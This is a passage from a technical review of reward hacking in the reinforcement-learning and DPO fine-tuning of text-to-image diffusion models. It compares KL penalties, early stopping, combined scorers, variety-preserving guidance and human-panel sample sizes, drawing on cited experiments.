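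Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, also studied direct reward maximisation but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, with the penalty set to keep divergence from the original model small and nearly constant. With longer training, the penalised model reached the same reward as the unpenalised one without losing image quality, so they argue that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early.

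*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports scores that support the claim about matching the reward. Training on PickScore raised that score from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.87 to 1.24 without the penalty and to 1.28 with it. Liu and colleagues saw no fall in image quality on this task when they left the penalty out, but the images lost their variety.

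The two findings may be partly compatible. A model can reach a given average score by making one high-scoring picture over and over, or by improving many different pictures a little. The penalty favours the second route because it stays closer to the reference model. But if the scorer overrates saturated colour, both routes can lead to saturated pictures. On this reading, the penalty protects variety better than it protects against a scorer's errors. The question remains open, because Liang, Zhang and Yang still saw recurring styles, among other faults, with the penalty.

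The right penalty weight also varies between models. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two generators by following PickScore's gradient in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. SDXL produced good images with a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Testing each weight took 32 GPU-hours.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to images whose scores look untrustworthy. An image's suspicion score is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% on the training reward but 40% and 30% on the other two has a suspicion score of $0.90-0.35=0.55$. In its direct reward maximisation experiments, penalising roughly the most suspicious 10% of images was enough to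 prevent reward hacking. The method can't flag an error that all the scorers share. ImageReward, for example, gives higher scores to saturated colour, much as HPS v2 does.

The clearest evidence that the penalty's strength matters in DPO comes from the language-model runs with a low $\beta$. Kang and colleagues' test of a lower $\beta$ on SD 1.5 is weak evidence either way, because its runs were of the usual length and ended before much damage would be expected.

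### Early stopping without a measure of quality

Early stopping ends training before quality falls. Liang and colleagues consider it necessary even when they train on several rewards. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward may keep rising while quality falls, and nobody is measuring true quality.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested whether easily collected statistics could signal damage to images during direct reward maximisation. They tracked the mean of each score, its standard deviation and its KL divergence from a reference distribution, using 50 images for one prompt. Human experts saw damage from step 200 of the run and attributed it to HPS. Ba and colleagues conclude that none of the three statistics is reliable.

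The evidence on the average CLIP score is less discouraging. The average fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500, which looks like a warning, but it had fallen only 7% when the damage began. The HPS score was also falling, which is odd for reward hacking. Average CLIP scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between prompts at the same step, so scoring different prompts each time could hide the decline. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

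The KL divergence jumped at step 200 for all four scorers in use, so it did not show which one was responsible. This makes it harder to remove a faulty scorer but does not matter for stopping the run. More seriously, the divergence for HPS fell from 20.0 at step 200 to 5.3 at step 300, when the damage was already under way. Anyone who checked only at step 300 would have seen a lower value than at step 100.

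Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model instead. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new images with examples of the damage that each scorer tends to cause, such as oversaturation and vertical stripes for HPS or blur and pixelation for CLIP. If GPT-4o detects early signs of this damage, the system removes the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In their run, it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and two open models agreed on 87.5% and 84.0%. Each check costs about 1.5 cents. The main weakness is that the examples cover only known kinds of damage, so a new kind might go unnoticed.

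A scorer kept out of training can also indicate when to stop, as PickScore did when it levelled off during training on DiNa-LRM. But once researchers use it to make that decision, it is no longer an independent measure of the final model.

Researchers can monitor offline DPO without a scorer by measuring the denoising error on winning images held out of training. A sustained rise in this error, which Diffusion-SDPO was designed to prevent, would be an imperfect warning, since some loss of likelihood seems harmless in language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs seems even less useful, because the released Diffusion-DPO model did poorly on that test.

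### Several rewards at once

Training on several rewards should help when an image that exploits one scorer gets a lower score from another. Liang and colleagues saw this in direct reward maximisation. A model trained only on GenEval drew the requested objects but often omitted the background, and adding HPS restored richer scenes. Combining the rewards reduced and delayed the problem, but with enough training the shortcuts could still become dominant.

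They also trained on CLIP, HPS v2.1 and GenEval together. The table compares the scores with those from training on each reward alone. All runs lasted 300 iterations.

| Generator | Reward | Score when trained on it alone | Score when trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | CLIP | 0.343 | 0.290 |
| SD 1.5 | HPS v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| SD 1.5 | GenEval | 0.639 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP | 0.303 | 0.277 |
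| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPS v2.1 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.976 | 0.924 |

Every score is lower when three rewards are combined, so some of the improvement in appearance may come from optimising each reward less. A comparison at equal reward would test this. Liang and colleagues report one against the KL penalty, but not one for combined rewards.

Ba and colleagues' method gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and four scorers rate them. The targets are the scores on the Pareto frontier, which belong to images that no other image equals or beats on all four scorers. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the frontier by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

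Ba and colleagues justify this by arguing that the usual loss, $C-\sum_k w_k R_k$, causes hacking because it gives every prompt the same upper bound $C$. That can't be quite right, because $C$ is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. The more important difference is that the usual loss always rewards a higher score, while theirs sets a target known to be attainable from the model's own images. This protection weakens in the second phase of training, when the targets come from the model's latest images and can keep rising.

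The team scored images with CLIP, HPS and two scorers it had developed earlier, ICT and HP. ICT measures how much of the prompt an image contains, and HP measures human preference. On PartiPrompts, 17.1% of the new model's images beat the untuned model's on all four scorers. Training on HP alone achieved 13.7%, and four weighted combinations of the scorers achieved 12.4% to 13.4%. Of the new model's images for the 1,632 prompts, 2.39% (39 images) lost on all four, against 2.57% (42 images) for the best combination.

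Ten annotators compared images for prompts from DiffusionDB. They preferred the new method to the untuned model 76.3% of the time, to one of the weighted combinations 79.6% and to HP alone 61.3%. All seven win rates in the study correspond to fractions with a denominator of 93, so each may come from as few as 93 judgements. If so, the margin of error on 61.3% is about ten percentage points. On all four scorers, HP alone beat the untuned model at least as often as every weighted combination did, which suggests that the choice of scorer mattered more than the number of scorers.

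Adding scorers has a limit that better weighting can't remove. Suppose scorer $k$ gives an image its true quality $q$, plus an error $b$ that all the scorers share, plus an independent error $e_k$. The average over $K$ scorers is

$$\bar s = q + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

If the shared and independent errors each have a variance of 1, averaging four scorers reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.25, and averaging more can't reduce it below 1. Training can still raise the average by increasing the shared error $b$. Requiring an improvement on every scorer separately doesn't help either, because a larger $b$ raises all the scores. If all four scorers overrate vivid colour, a more vivid but worse image can score higher on all four.

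The DPO experiments on inpainting fit both sides of this argument. People liked the ensemble-trained models, but in some runs the scores from four scorers rose together while GPT-4's ratings fell. It therefore makes sense to add a scorer that makes different errors. Hong and colleagues did this in direct reward maximisation by combining HPS v2 with ArtifactReward, which checks for malformed objects.

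### Keeping variety

Jena and colleagues prove that if training maximises only average reward, the best solution for each prompt is to generate only the highest-scoring image, because moving probability to it from any other image raises the average. They say the proof holds for any fine-tuning method, including DPO. But DPO's objective contains a KL penalty, so its ideal solution keeps some probability on every image the reference model can make.

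Their remedy, annealed importance guidance (AIG), works at generation time. At each denoising step it mixes the predictions of the original and tuned models:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad \gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

With $p=2$, the tuned model has no weight at the first, noisiest step, a quarter of the weight halfway through, and nearly all of it at the end. The original model therefore sets the layout, where most of the variety arises, and the tuned model adds the style. Users can change $p$ without retraining.

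Jena and colleagues tested AIG on SD 1.4 and SDXL after direct reward maximisation with PickScore or HPS v2. They compared it with the KL penalty and with shrinking the tuned model's weight changes. At a given reward, AIG kept more variety than either alternative in models trained on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller in models trained on HPS v2.

In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. For each prompt, they saw nine images from each method side by side so they could judge variety. They preferred AIG to the tuned model without it for both variety and quality, and saw no loss of fit to the prompt. The study did not include the KL penalty, so only the automatic measures show that AIG works better than the penalty. AIG can't do much to correct the number or position of objects, because the original model controls the early steps.

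Jena and colleagues noticed that tuning on PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than tuning on HPS v2, even when the prompts were harmless, though they give no counts. They attribute this to the many unsafe prompts in Pick-a-Pic, whereas the HPS v2 team used ChatGPT to clean up its prompts. They found the images from PickScore tuning more attractive, however. Diffusion-DPO usually trains on Pick-a-Pic v2, so it could learn the same tendency without using a scorer.

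For DPO itself, the most direct evidence on variety is the SEE-DPO study, in which an added entropy term raised people's ratings for it.

### Optimisation at generation time

Some methods leave the generator's weights alone and adjust the random noise that goes into a single picture until the scorer rates it highly. This confines any damage to that picture but doesn't prevent it. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a fly and an earlier method, direct noise optimisation (DNO), adjusts the noise to raise the aesthetic score. The result scores highly but no longer shows a fly. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so the score includes no penalty for the missing fly.

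DNO penalises unlikely noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. MIRA instead aims to keep the image close to what the generator would have made from the original noise $z_0$. To the negative reward it adds

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z,c)\|^2\Big)\right]$$

where $z$ is the adjusted noise and $s$ is the model's score function, which is a rescaled version of its noise prediction. The team presents this as a stand-in for the KL divergence. It compares only the lengths of the predictions along the two paths, so two quite different images could in principle incur no penalty.

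MIRA seems to help in practice. Its images stayed closer to SD 1.5's ordinary images than DNO's did, scoring 0.063 on a measure of distance against DNO's 0.281. MIRA reached lower aesthetic scores, yet people preferred its images to DNO's 80.3% of the time. On SDXL, with HPS v2 as the reward, the figure was only 55.8%. MIRA also makes 50 rounds of adjustments for each image. With equal computing time and the aesthetic score as the reward, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to the best of 50 ordinary samples on only 24 of 45 prompts (53.3%).

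These results all come from maximising a reward directly. A variant, MIRA-DPO, applies a DPO loss to pairs of noise vectors when the reward has no usable gradient. The evidence for it is mainly example images, in which it reduced the file size of pictures of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit while keeping the animals recognisable.

### What each kind of judge can detect

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SD 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then measured other scores held out from training. Their method, SGPO, uses the scorer's reward only in the middle stage of denoising and pushes the last steps towards the pretrained model's output. DDPO and SGPO maximise the reward directly, while D3PO uses DPO. LPIPS measures visual differences between images, so higher values mean more variety.

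| Model | Aesthetic (trained on) | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.280 | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.266 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 21.10 | 0.276 | 0.829 | 0.640 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.278 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

The three tuned models look equally improved on the aesthetic score, but all three held-out scorers rated the images from DDPO and D3PO as worse than before tuning. This is evidence that scorer-labelled DPO can have the same problem as direct reward maximisation, although D3PO lost much less variety than DDPO. Held-out scorers can't detect errors they share with the training scorer. Guidance-aware evaluation covers one known example, the preference for strong guidance. Detecting a loss of variety requires a separate measure such as LPIPS.

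A vision-language judge can check for specific faults, such as a malformed hand or a missing requested object. Its judgements can come close to human opinion, as when GPT-4o chose MIRA over DNO on 80.0% of animal prompts. But they depend on the instructions. Zhai and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to consider how well each image maximised the reward, as well as its realism and fit to the prompt, so the result partly reflects the reward. Such a judge may also have its own biases.

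A blind human panel measures preference directly, including reactions to faults that nobody thought to ask about. But people in a hurry overlook missing details and tend to favour attractive faces even when asked about image quality. Raters can notice a loss of variety only if they see several images for the same prompt, as in the study by Jena and colleagues.

### How many comparisons a panel needs

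Suppose people truly prefer the new model's image 55% of the time. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, where 50% would mean no preference. The number of independent comparisons they need is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 783$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,050 comparisons. With 300 comparisons, a common size for these studies, the chance is about 41%, and with 100 it is about 17%. If the true win rate is 60%, 194 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance.

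Repeated votes on the same pair of images add less information than votes on different pairs, because people tend to agree about a given pair. If $m$ people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, dividing the total number of votes by $1+(m-1)\rho$ gives the equivalent number of independent votes. Zhai and colleagues used 50 prompts on SDXL. If each prompt had 20 votes with a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 votes would be equivalent to about 208 independent ones. At that correlation, even unlimited voters on 50 prompts would provide the equivalent of no more than 250 independent votes, and a result of 55.8% needs about 290 to rule out an even split.

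Ties raise the number further. If 40% of comparisons are ties, as in the inpainting study, getting 783 clear choices takes about 1,305 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is less than four hours of work in total. A panel large enough to compare two finished models is therefore practical, even if using one for every checkpoint and setting is not.
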